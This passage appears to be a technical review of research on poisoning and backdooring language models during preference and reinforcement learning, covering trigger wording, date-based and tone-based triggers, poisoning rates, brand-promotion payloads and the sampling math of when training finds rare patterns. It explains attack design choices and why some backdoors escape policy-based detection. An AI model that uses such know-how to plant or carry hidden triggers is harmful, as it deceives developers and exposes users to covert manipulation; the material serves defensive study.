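The DPO loss doesn't guarantee success, because training can also widen the gap between the two answers by making the rejected one less probable. But DPO is a useful control for whether the policy's need to discover a pattern by sampling matters. If the policy learns a pattern through DPO but not through PPO, with the same comparisons and the same SFT model, a plausible explanation is that it didn't sample the pattern during PPO. If it fails to learn the pattern through either method, something else is probably the cause.

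Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, ran nearly this control for SUDO. They poisoned the same harmlessness comparisons in the same way, but trained with DPO. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 after five epochs.

| Poisoning rate | Records chosen at random | Records chosen by score |
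|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

To choose records by score, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean DPO model and then poisoned the comparisons with the largest gap in implicit reward. Their attacker wants to make the model harmful, and flipping a label that the clean model would have fitted confidently has the strongest effect on training. RankPoison instead selects comparisons with small gaps, because its attacker wants to leave safety intact.

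The paper's main result, that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough, holds only for records chosen by score and only after several epochs. After two epochs, the rating at 0.5% was 2.1, compared with 2.0 for randomly chosen records. With random selection, DPO needed about 4% to 5% of the data to be poisoned, roughly the same as PPO in the SUDO experiment.

Removing the need to sample therefore did not lower the threshold much. This suggests that difficulty discovering harmful responses did not limit the SUDO attack, which makes sense if the policy already complied with some harmful requests. The evidence is indirect because Pathmanathan and colleagues used a different fine-tuning method, more epochs and a different measure of harm.

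Choosing by score also requires knowing which model the developers will train, because the most influential records differed between models. Those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, and Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. Without that knowledge, an annotator's results would probably be closer to those in the random column.

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used DPO to test a payload that a policy would rarely produce by chance. In 3% of the comparisons from a public dataset, they added the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompt and had GPT-4o-mini work a name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, into the preferred answer. They left the supervised fine-tuning stage clean. They then compared how often each of 22 poisoned models mentioned the name after the trigger with the rate for a cleanly trained model.

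Of the 160,800 preferred answers in the original data, only 38 mentioned Starbucks and 56 mentioned Tesla. After poisoning, the trigger raised mentions of Starbucks by 97.5 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b and mentions of Tesla by 64.8 points. In 21 of the 22 models, mention rates without the trigger stayed within 3 points of the clean model's on average. The SFT models had learned from the same preferred answers, so they probably mentioned Starbucks very rarely, although counts in the training data don't directly measure how often a model does so. PPO would then have had few answers mentioning Starbucks to reinforce.

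The attack did not work in every case. Averaged over four names, the increase ranged from 0.7 points in Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The rarity of a name in the data doesn't explain the failures either. Llama-2-7b learned Starbucks almost completely (94.9 points) but hardly learned Tesla (4.3 points), although the data mentioned Tesla slightly more often.

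In a second test, Fu and colleagues flipped labels in 5% of another dataset to make answers worse in one respect when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty scores fell by less than 12. So the choice of payload matters even when the policy does not have to discover it.

Another training method falls between DPO and PPO. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) describes how a backdoored teacher can pass on a prompt-side trigger this way, using a small share of triggered prompts and no target answers. The loss compares the two models' full probability distributions, so the teacher can influence a token's probability without the student having to sample that token.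 The training update for a token still shrinks with the student's own probability for it, so the student is slow to learn rare tokens.

### From a fixed word to a tone of voice

The Tesla experiments also show how much a trigger's wording matters. Fu and colleagues kept the payload the same and changed only the words added to the prompt. The table gives the rise in mentions of Tesla, in percentage points.

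| Trigger | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "....." | 20.6 | 1.9 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| ":)" | 5.1 | 48.3 |

Llama-3-8b learned to mention Tesla almost every time after SUDO, so the attack with "What do you think?" failed because the model didn't link that trigger to the payload. Fu and colleagues observe that triggers unrelated to the surrounding text tend to work better. A word like "please" probably also appears in many clean prompts whose preferred answers don't mention Tesla, which weakens the association. The words that work best are also the easiest for a reviewer to notice, so an attacker has to trade reliability against concealment.

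A trigger can be a range of dates instead of one fixed string. Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to every prompt, with 2022 or 2023 in clean records and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned ones. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 when the prompt gave any year from 2020 to 2023, and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which never appeared in training. The model had learned something like "from 2024 onward", so a backdoor of this kind could start working after deployment without anyone inserting a special word.

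*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an angry tone as the trigger. The attacker wants the model to help with violent requests when the user sounds angry, and to behave normally otherwise. The backdoor depends on both topic and tone, so a tester who writes violent requests in a neutral tone would see only refusals.

Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate more than 5,000 angry messages on subjects such as sports, work and family disputes. Three people checked 470 of them and judged about 97% to express anger. An attacker can't poison enough records to cover every way of being angry, so the researchers grouped similar messages and used one representative from each group. They tested the attack on 560 messages held out of training and report that it generalized to these significantly better than attacks built on fixed triggers.

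GREAT uses supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, with poisoned data in both stages. It shows that a policy can learn a diffuse trigger from examples of the payload. It doesn't test whether a reward model would learn the same trigger from flipped labels, or whether PPO would transfer it to the policy.

Users don't type SUDO by accident, so the attacker has to enter the word or share it with someone. With a natural trigger, such as anger in a message, ordinary users set off the backdoor without meaning to. This makes the harm more widespread but also gives the developer more chances to notice it.

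### Rewards that do not come from a trained reward model

Two experiments from 2026 replace the reward model with another scorer. They test the last step of the attack, in which a reward that favors harmful compliance after a trigger changes the policy. Neither corrupts a learned reward model, so neither tests how mislabeled comparisons distort a scorer.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the scorer is a program that checks the final answer to a problem. The attacker leaves the program unchanged and adds 200 items to a training set of about 8,000 mathematics, 13,000 science or 10,000 programming problems. Each item combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request, inside a long set of instructions that acts as the trigger. Because of the layout, a model that refuses the request stops before solving the problem and earns no reward. A model that complies goes on to solve the problem and earns the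 reward, so training favors compliance even though the program scores every answer correctly.

The researchers trained with GRPO. After training on the mathematics set, the rate of harmful answers to prompts with the trigger rose from 13.9% to 67.1% in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and from 9.0% to 75.7% in Llama 3 with 8 billion. After training on the clean problems alone, the rates were 15.6% and 10.7%. On prompts without the trigger, the backdoored models were about as safe as the cleanly trained ones.

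The attacker in this design can make discovery easier by writing a helpful prompt. Before training, adding the trigger text raised the Qwen model's compliance on one set of harmful requests from 2% to 18%. The researchers also tested candidate items on other open models and kept only those for which at least one sampled answer both complied and solved the problem. Without this filter, the backdoor's success rate on the same requests was 9.3% instead of 59.0%.

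That drop fits the idea that a policy must sometimes produce the payload before training can reinforce it. But the filter also removes items that a model can solve while ignoring the harmful request, and training on them would reward the wrong behavior. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The researchers also favored items whose outcomes varied most, since GRPO learns only from score differences. Dropping that preference lowered success from 59.0% to 42.6%.

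The attack worked about equally well when the researchers added more clean problems and kept the number of poisoned items fixed. In the SUDO experiment, however, the poisoned share of the data seemed to matter. The difference may arise because Rando and Tramèr's clean prompts trained the policy against the payload, while clean mathematics problems do not.

The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on 200 poisoned examples, using a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning did slightly better on requests like those in training (78.8% against 68.9%) but much worse on unfamiliar agent and coding tasks (38.9% against 81.9%). Rando and Tramèr similarly found that fine-tuning alone failed to produce a general jailbreak. In a further comparison, attacks through a poisoned reward model had the lowest success of the three methods, although the 50 to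 200 poisoned examples may have been too few.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a language model as the judge and deliberately rewarded misbehavior. In their main experiment, the trigger was a harmful request rewritten as a mathematics problem. Before training, the open model gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests. This rose to 82% after 60 steps of GRPO and 92% after 120 steps.

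The same training was slower on models that the researchers had first taught to follow written principles. These models started at 1.4% or less and reached 51% to 71% after 60 steps, then 85% to 91% after 120. One of the principles forbade helping with serious harm, but a model trained without that rule also started below 1% and reached only 59% after 60 steps. A low starting rate may therefore account for some of the delay, regardless of the principles' content.

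Khursheed and colleagues ran a side experiment in which the model had no head start. The trigger was a fixed opening message in which the user claims to be one of the people who grade the model and to give low scores for cautious answers. Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers on 313 test requests, with or without this message. The judge then rewarded full answers to harmful requests when the message was present and penalized them when it was absent. After 150 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of the requests with the message and to fewer than 1% without it. They ran this experiment only once.

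Midway through the run, the model also complied with up to a third of the requests that lacked the opener, so it learned to comply before it learned to limit compliance to requests with the opener. Half of the training prompts carried the trigger, so the model had as many chances to be rewarded for harmful compliance as to be penalized for it. With SUDO at a 5% poisoning rate, penalties would have far outnumbered rewards. A paraphrase of the opener that shared none of its key words also activated the finished backdoor, and versions that denied the user was a grader activated it less strongly.

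The model may have complied occasionally even when its measured rate was zero. The study's usual test samples three answers per request and counts the request as harmful only if their average rating reaches 3 out of 5, so it could miss a single harmful answer among the three. Training sampled 256 answers to harmful requests with the opener at every step, so an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance would appear about once every four steps.

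The judge also gave partial credit. It rated how completely and usefully an answer met the request, so a vague or incomplete answer scored above a flat refusal. The policy could therefore move toward full compliance through small improvements that were each rewarded, which would not be possible if the reward depended on one exact string.

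## When can training find a response pattern the model almost never produces?

When only the complete pattern earns the reward, whether training finds it depends mainly on the sampling rate q (the probability that a single answer contains the pattern) and the number of answers the policy generates during training.

### What "never" can mean

Saying that a model "never" produces a pattern can mean that q is exactly zero, that q is too small for the pattern to be likely to appear during the training run, or only that nobody has sampled enough answers to see it.

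The sampling procedure can make a pattern's probability exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. In principle, it can therefore write any string. But developers often discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most probable tokens at each position. If k is 50 and the pattern needs the token ranked 51st, the policy can't write the pattern, however long the training run, unless training on other answers happens to move that token into the top 50.

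Without such a cutoff, q can still be too small for training to find the pattern. A string of four tokens, each with a chance of one in 32,000, has a q of about 10^−18, and no training run produces anywhere near 10^18 answers. But a run of 100,000 answers should contain a pattern with a q of 0.1% about 100 times, even though most people who try the model will never see it.

A test that finds no examples of the pattern can't easily distinguish these cases. If none of n answers contains the pattern, its rate q is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 8,192 answers, Wu and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.037%, or about one in 2,700. A pattern that never appeared in 8,192 answers could therefore still appear about 37 times in 100,000.

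The rate also depends on the sampling temperature, because lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the most likely token has a probability of 90% and the pattern's token has 1%, a ratio of 90 to 1. At 0.6, the temperature Wu and colleagues used for their tests, the ratio becomes about 1,800 to 1. A rate measured at one temperature can therefore be very different from the rate in a training run at another.

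### How long the first example takes

Let W be the average number of answers the policy writes up to and including the first one with the pattern. The first answer lacks the pattern with probability 1 − q, in which case the policy still needs W more answers on average. So W = 1 + (1 − q)W, which gives W = 1/q. The chance that at least one of N answers contains the pattern is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Sampling rate q | Average wait, in answers | Chance of an example in 32 answers | Chance in 100,000 answers |
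|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 19 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3% | almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 10% |

The 5.3% in the first row comes from Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments with brand names. If q is the probability that an answer contains the pattern, a model that writes 1/q answers has only a 63% chance of producing at least one example, and it needs about 3/q answers to reach 95%.

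The column for 32 answers applies to best-of-N with N = 32. If the bonus is large enough for the pattern to win whenever it appears, a starting rate of 5.3% puts the pattern into 82% of the selected answers. Fine-tuning on those answers would make it the policy's normal behavior. At a starting rate of 0.1%, the first round selects the pattern for only 3% of prompts. If fine-tuning reproduced that share exactly, the next two rounds would raise it to 64% and then almost 100%. These figures are optimistic for the attacker, because real fine-tuning doesn't reproduce rates exactly and the pattern won't always beat a much better answer.

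The same calculation for a q of one in a million gives an average of 3% after three rounds, but that average is misleading. With 10,000 prompts, the first round draws 320,000 answers, and there is a 27% chance that the pattern appears in them at least once. In the other 73% of cases, the fine-tuning data contain no example for the policy to imitate.

### What an unsampled answer adds to the update

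PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which change the network's weights in the direction that raises the average reward. For one prompt, write π(x) for the policy's probability of answer x and r(x) for its score. The average reward is the sum of π(x) r(x) over all possible answers. Its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is the sum of r(x) ∇π(x). Because ∇π(x) equals π(x) ∇ln π(x), this is the same as the sum of

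π(x) r(x) ∇ln π(x).

The factor π(x) makes the gradient an average over the policy's own answers, so training can estimate it from n samples:

gradient ≈ (1/n) × the sum of A(x_i) ∇ln π(x_i) over the sampled answers x_1 to x_n,

where A is the advantage. An answer that the policy did not sample has no term in this sum. If none of the samples contains the pattern, the update is exactly what it would have been with a bonus of zero.

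Over many batches, the average update toward the pattern is proportional to q, the probability that the policy writes it. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of writing the pattern, and the slope of the average reward is b × q(1 − q), where b is the bonus. Since q changes with the log-odds at a rate of q(1 − q), it grows at a rate roughly proportional to b × q² while it is small. The time the pattern needs to become common is therefore roughly proportional to 1/q, using the starting value of q. A pattern that starts at 0.1% needs about 100 times as long as one that starts at 10%.

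If two patterns earn the same bonus, the one the policy already writes more often grows faster and can take over before the other becomes common. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, however, reasoning about how to obtain reward can start out less likely than behaviors that score well without it and still dominate, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. A response-side trigger with a flat bonus may have a similar advantage over narrower tricks, since it earns reward on every prompt.

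GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which limits what the attacker can gain from a larger bonus. If no answer in a group contains the pattern, the bonus doesn't change any rewards, so training doesn't push the model toward the pattern. If one answer in a group of 16 contains it and the answers otherwise score the same, a bonus of b raises the group's average by b/16, leaving that answer 15b/16 above the average. The standard deviation is b√15/16, so the normalized advantage is √15, or about 3.9, regardless of the size of b.

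That is the highest advantage any answer in a group of 16 can have. With a learned reward model, the other answers will usually differ in score. If the standard deviation of their scores is 1 and the answer with the pattern is otherwise average, a bonus of 0.5 gives an advantage of 0.5, a bonus of 2 gives 1.7 and a bonus of 10 gives 3.6. A larger bonus therefore helps the pattern stand out from ordinary differences in quality, but only up to that maximum, and it doesn't make the first example appear any sooner.

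One example may not be enough. If each example multiplies the pattern's probability q by m, and nothing else changes q, the average waits are 1/q samples, then 1/(mq), then 1/(m²q), and so on. They add up to m/(m − 1) times the first wait, which is twice the first wait for m = 2 and six times for m = 1.2. PPO makes a small m likely. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a version of PPO whose objective stops favoring a further rise once an answer's probability has grown by a set fraction, such as 20%, within one iteration.

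Training on other answers can make the pattern rarer. Wu and colleagues measured how widely a model's final answers to mathematics problems varied, using entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. Entropy fell from 1.30 before reinforcement learning to 0.66 afterward in one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it fell in every other model they compared. If a policy's answers become similarly less varied before it finds the pattern, the wait will be longer than 1/q.

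### What the reward favors and what the search reaches

Training with a KL penalty maximizes the average of r(x) − β ln( π(x) / π_ref(x) ) over the policy's answers, where π_ref(x) is the SFT model's probability of answer x. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve this average, so the expression must have the same value for every answer. Call that value c. Solving for π(x) gives π_ref(x) × exp( (r(x) − c)/β ), so the best policy's probabilities are proportional to

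π_ref(x) × exp( r(x)/β ).

If β is 0.1, the bonus is 2, q is 10^−6, and the answers otherwise score the same, the bonus multiplies the pattern's weight by e^20, or about 485 million. This raises its weight from 10^−6 to about 485, while all the other answers together have a weight of about 1. The best policy therefore writes the pattern about 99.8% of the time.

But a run that draws 100,000 answers from the starting policy has only about a 10% chance of containing the pattern at least once. In the other 90% of runs, the policy never receives the bonus, so it will probably still write the pattern about as rarely as it did at the start. The formula describes where training would end if the policy could try every answer. It doesn't include sample size, so it can't show whether a particular run reaches that point.

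The pattern's rarity also affects the best policy much less than it affects the search for a first example. The best policy writes the pattern half the time when the bonus equals about β × ln(1/q), which is 1.38 in this example. If the pattern were ten times rarer, the bonus would only need to rise by 0.23, to 1.61, but the first example would take ten times as long to find. Doubling the penalty strength β to 0.2 cuts the pattern's share of the best policy's responses from 99.8% to 2.2%, but hardly changes the chance of finding the first example. Only when q is exactly zero does the best policy never write the pattern, because zero times any exponential is still zero, and in that case the search can't find it either.

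*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which parts of the space of possible policies the reward function ever evaluates. A clean policy therefore gives a defender only weak evidence that the reward model is clean. Xie and colleagues' ReGap, for example, infers rewards from the policy's probabilities, so it can't reveal a bonus that training never found. The bonus stays in the reward model, and if developers reuse it for ten runs of 100,000 answers each, the chance that at least one run finds the pattern is 63%, compared with 10% for a single run.

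### Why rare rewards also teach slowly

Small gradients can also make learning difficult, in addition to missing samples. Razin and colleagues (2023) proved that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the network and the length of the answer. The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each iteration.

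Suppose the pattern scores 1 and everything else scores −1. If the model produces the pattern with probability q = 50%, the standard deviation of the reward is 1. If q is one in a million, the standard deviation is 0.002, and the upper limit on the gradient is about 63 times lower. The gradient itself can shrink far more than the limit does. For the policy with one adjustable number, it shrinks by a factor of 250,000.

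The theorem concerns the exact gradient, averaged over every possible answer, so even a training method that used every answer would move slowly. Learning was still extremely slow in controlled experiments that Razin and colleagues designed to rule out poor exploration as the cause. In three of seven text-generation datasets, they also found many prompts on which GPT-2 or T5-base, both small, older models, got low scores that barely varied. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning solved the problem, but raising the learning rate or the temperature did not. For some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. An attacker who can seed the pattern before reinforcement learning could exploit the same effect.

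A later paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), proves that the time needed to raise the average reward grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward's variance. The variance is measured over the starting policy's answers, so a reward model that works well for one policy can be nearly useless for another. The proof of this second point assumes a tabular policy, in which every answer has its own adjustable number. For a backdoor, this dependence on the policy means that tests on the reward model alone can't establish how dangerous a response-side trigger is. A bonus for naming a brand may quickly change a policy that sometimes names it and have no visible effect on one that never does.

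Reward variance can be high even when training isn't learning the pattern. If the variance comes from differences in answer quality and the pattern's bonus adds almost none, the gradient pushes the model toward better answers.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) track individual traits, which are measurable properties of an answer, instead of the whole reward. They define ω as an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step. The change in a trait's average level is the covariance between ω and the trait. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

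If the trait is whether the pattern appears, its average level is q, and the equation simplifies so that the new q equals the old q times the average ω of the answers that contain the pattern. A q of zero therefore stays at zero. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a toy policy that has 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Traits that correlate with high reward become more common even though the reward doesn't depend on them, but the level of a trait that none of the answers displays can't change.

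The equation is exact, but it doesn't explain what makes ω large. In a real language model, researchers also have to estimate the covariance from sampled answers. If no sampled answer contains the pattern, the estimate is zero, even if q has just risen tenfold from one in a million. A developer who monitors training this way will miss a rare pattern until it is common enough to appear in the samples.

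Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, another framework for the same problem. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo wants to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address them. Debate about why traits spread has been mostly qualitative, and the researchers hope that measurements will provide a common way to test the competing arguments.

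### Ways around the wait

The gradient argument makes four assumptions, each of which can be false: the bonus is all or nothing, training on one answer doesn't affect the others, q is the same for every prompt, and the policy learns only from its own samples.

Training can find a rare pattern much sooner if the reward model gives partial credit. Suppose a pattern consists of four words, and each appears independently in one answer out of 30, so all four appear together in one out of 810,000. If the reward model gives the bonus only for the complete pattern, 100,000 answers will probably contain no rewarded example. If it gives a quarter of the bonus for each word, about one answer in eight earns some reward, and the policy can learn the words separately. Once each word appears in half of the answers, the complete pattern appears in one out of 16.

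Learned reward models probably give some unintended partial credit, because neural networks tend to score similar texts similarly. A tester who knows the pattern can check this by scoring answers that contain only pieces of it. Wu and colleagues suggest that something related may explain why reinforcement learning sometimes helps on puzzles that require many correct steps. The model can already do the individual steps but rarely gets them all right in one answer, and rewarding the occasional complete solution may make it better at combining them. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

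Shared parameters are another way for an unsampled answer to become more probable. In a tabular policy, training on one answer affects the others only by taking probability from them or giving it back. A language model uses the same weights for all its answers. After a small update with learning rate η, the change in the log-probability of an unsampled answer y is approximately

η × the average of A(x_i) × [ ∇ln π(x_i) · ∇ln π(y) ] over the sampled answers.

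The product in brackets is positive when a weight change that favors x_i also favors y. For example, rewarding "Great question!" would probably also raise the probability of "Good question!" Such effects can accumulate quickly. If each update raised y's log-probability by 0.1, 70 updates would make y about 1,100 times as probable, raising q from one in a million to roughly one in 1,000.

The formula contains the advantages of the sampled answers but not the reward for y, so the attacker's bonus on an unsampled string can't make that string more likely. Some other reward has to do that, which is plausible for a brand name when the reward model already favors product recommendations. There is no reason to expect a random string to become more likely rather than less.

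A policy can also copy a pattern from the prompt. Language models often repeat text they have just read, so a string that is nearly impossible in most answers may be fairly likely when the prompt contains it. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the string and the policy copies it 1% of the time. Copying alone then puts the string in one answer per 100,000, which is ten times the rate given by a q of one in a million.

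Soubki and colleagues showed that training can strongly reinforce copying. They gave a small Qwen2.5 model multiple-choice arithmetic problems along with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers, with 12,800 answers per run. When the suggestion had been right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. Because the policy only had to choose among four letters, the experiment doesn't show how a policy discovers a rare string. The reinforcement of copying could also be a problem for the attacker, because a policy that finds a bonus by copying may learn to repeat what the prompt contains, and may then not write the string when the prompt leaves it out.

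Finally, the samples may come from another model. If that model writes the pattern in 1% of its answers, training will meet the pattern about once every 100 answers, however rarely the policy would write it. Standard policy-gradient methods correct for the mismatch by weighting each answer by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For a policy with a q of one in a million, that weight is 1/10,000, which cancels the 10,000-fold increase in how often the pattern appears and leaves the average update unchanged. Training then meets the pattern reliably but still learns it slowly. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO don't apply this weight, so both can teach the pattern at full strength.

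### Can reinforcement learning exceed its starting model?

Researchers who study reasoning similarly disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Trained models usually score higher when k is 1, but their starting models often catch up when k is large. Wu and colleagues count Yue and colleagues (2025) among those who conclude that the training mostly works within the starting model's abilities. On the other side, they cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed a long training procedure called ProRL. Liu and colleagues argue that starting models catch up only in areas where they were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add substantially elsewhere.

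Wu and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models, problem by problem. Of 3,404 problems, ProRL's second version and its starting model both solved 2,388 at least once, with between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per problem in most of the tests. Only the trained model solved another 48, only the starting model solved another 175, and neither solved the remaining 793. All eight trained models they examined lost more problems than they gained, although some differences were small, such as 23 lost and 16 gained.

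One large gain in reliability came on a puzzle that requires coloring a graph with 20 vertices. The starting model almost never succeeded on a single attempt but solved 90% of the puzzles when it had 4,096 attempts at each. After ProRL training, the first version of the trained model solved 88% on a single attempt. A very low starting rate therefore need not prevent training from finding a pattern that the model can already produce occasionally.

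The disagreement over whether the trained model has exceeded its starting model in such a case is partly about how rare a solution must be to count as out of reach. A language model gives every answer some probability, so training can only change how likely each answer is. Even the 48 gained problems don't show that the starting model had no chance of solving them, because zero successes in 8,192 attempts is compatible with a success rate of one in 2,700.

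Counting successes over thousands of attempts can also overstate the starting model's ability. If a wrong method produces the right final answer once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 4,096. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests check only the final answer and that rare mistakes by the checker matter more when there are many attempts. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who count an answer only if its reasoning is also sound and find better evidence that the training teaches correct reasoning.

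A comparison with supervised fine-tuning suggests that the source of the training answers matters. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same mathematics dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO. On one benchmark, Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of problems with a single attempt and the fine-tuned model solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the starting model solved 63%, the fine-tuned model 67%, and the DAPO model 55%. Imitating supplied solutions therefore widened the range of problems the model could solve, while training on its own samples narrowed it. Because the comparison is between two complete training recipes, other differences between them may have contributed.

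These experiments used language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and training methods from 2025, so they don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. They also apply only loosely to backdoors, because a mathematics problem usually has many correct solutions that share steps with problems the model can already solve. Training on those problems can raise the success rate before the first correct answer appears. Praise for a brand is somewhat similar, since it can be phrased in many ways and resembles ordinary recommendations. An arbitrary string has only one correct form, and training on other answers does little to help the policy find it.

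## Best-of-Venom: names in the answer that earn high reward

Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a policy praise or criticize a chosen name in its answers, whatever the user asked. The prompts contain no trigger, so the attack depends on the policy writing the name on its own. Most of the attacks worked, but supervised fine-tuning had already trained the policy on answers containing the name, so it is hard to tell what effect the reward model could have had alone.

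### The poisoned comparisons

The six names were Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, Refugees and Shell. For each name, one attack aimed for favorable mentions and another for unfavorable ones. The researchers ran every attack on two public datasets, for a total of 24 combinations. From the first, HH-RLHF, they used about 44,000 comparisons of helpful answers. The second, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), has about 349,000 comparisons of Reddit replies to 39,000 questions, with preferences taken from users' votes.

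The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 model to write the poisoned answers. They gave it the preferred answer and asked for a similar one, written as if by someone with a positive or negative view of the name. In one conversation, a user asks whether to apply an anti-wrinkle cream every day. The poisoned answer repeats the original advice to start early, then adds that Coca Cola has been preventing thirst for over 130 years.

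They built three kinds of comparison from these answers.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Added to HH-RLHF | Added to SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the wanted sentiment | Originally rejected answer | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Name in the wanted sentiment | Name in the opposite sentiment | 500 | 750 |
| Originally rejected answer | Name in the opposite sentiment | 500 | 750 |

Comparisons in which an originally rejected answer loses teach the reward model to favor the name, while those in which a mention with the opposite sentiment loses teach it which sentiment to favor. On HH-RLHF, a reward model trained without the opposite-sentiment comparisons scored a mention in the wrong sentiment above the originally preferred answer 99.4% of the time, compared with 21.3% when they were included.

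The poisoned comparisons made up 4.6% of HH-RLHF and 1% of SHP. The researchers also added the answers containing the wanted mention to the supervised fine-tuning data, where they made up 2.3% and 5.1%, respectively. The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, with 3 billion parameters, and the policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion. After supervised fine-tuning, the policy went through three rounds of best-of-32.

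### What the reward model learned

The main test compared the poisoned answer with the originally preferred one. The reward model never saw this comparison in training, where both kinds of answer were only labeled as better than something else. The table shows how often the model scored the poisoned answer higher, averaged over the six names. For the last column, the researchers replaced the name in the poisoned answer with a similar one, such as Pepsi in place of Coca Cola.

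| Dataset and sentiment | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model | Poisoned reward model, similar name |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, positive | 30.5% | 95.2% | 76.2% |
| HH-RLHF, negative | 13.9% | 80.4% | 51.3% |
| SHP, positive | 62.1% | 91.2% | 74.9% |
| SHP, negative | 67.4% | 88.5% | 75.9% |

As in the SUDO experiment, accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, staying at about 72% for HH-RLHF and 73% for SHP.

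The change is clearest on HH-RLHF, where the clean reward model usually scored the poisoned answer lower. On SHP, the clean model already preferred the poisoned answer about two times in three, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes more polished replies than Reddit users. A score of about 90% on SHP is therefore weaker evidence that the reward model learned a large bonus for the name.

Length could also explain part of the preference. On HH-RLHF, choosing the longer answer would pick the poisoned one 76.8% of the time. But replacing the name with a similar one considerably lowered the poisoned model's preference while hardly changing the length, so the name itself mattered.

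The drop varied a lot between names. With positive sentiment on HH-RLHF, the reward model preferred the poisoned answer 97.0% of the time when it mentioned Coca Cola and 86.4% when it mentioned Pepsi. Replacing Antifa with FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, lowered the figure from 94.0% to 55.7%. Some of the bonus therefore seems to extend to closely related names. A policy that mentions other soft drink brands would then earn part of the bonus before it learns to mention Coca Cola.

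With half as much poisoned data, the reward model still learned to prefer answers that mention the name. On HH-RLHF, it chose the poisoned answer over the preferred one 86.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the full amount, averaged over both sentiments. But it mostly no longer distinguished between sentiments, and preferred an answer that mentioned the name with the wrong sentiment to the original answer in about four cases out of five.

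### What the policy learned

Baumgärtner and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each test prompt and checked whether the top-ranked answer mentioned the name with the wanted sentiment. They counted an attack as successful if the share of prompts where it did tended to rise over the rounds and ended at 10% or more. By this measure, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded.

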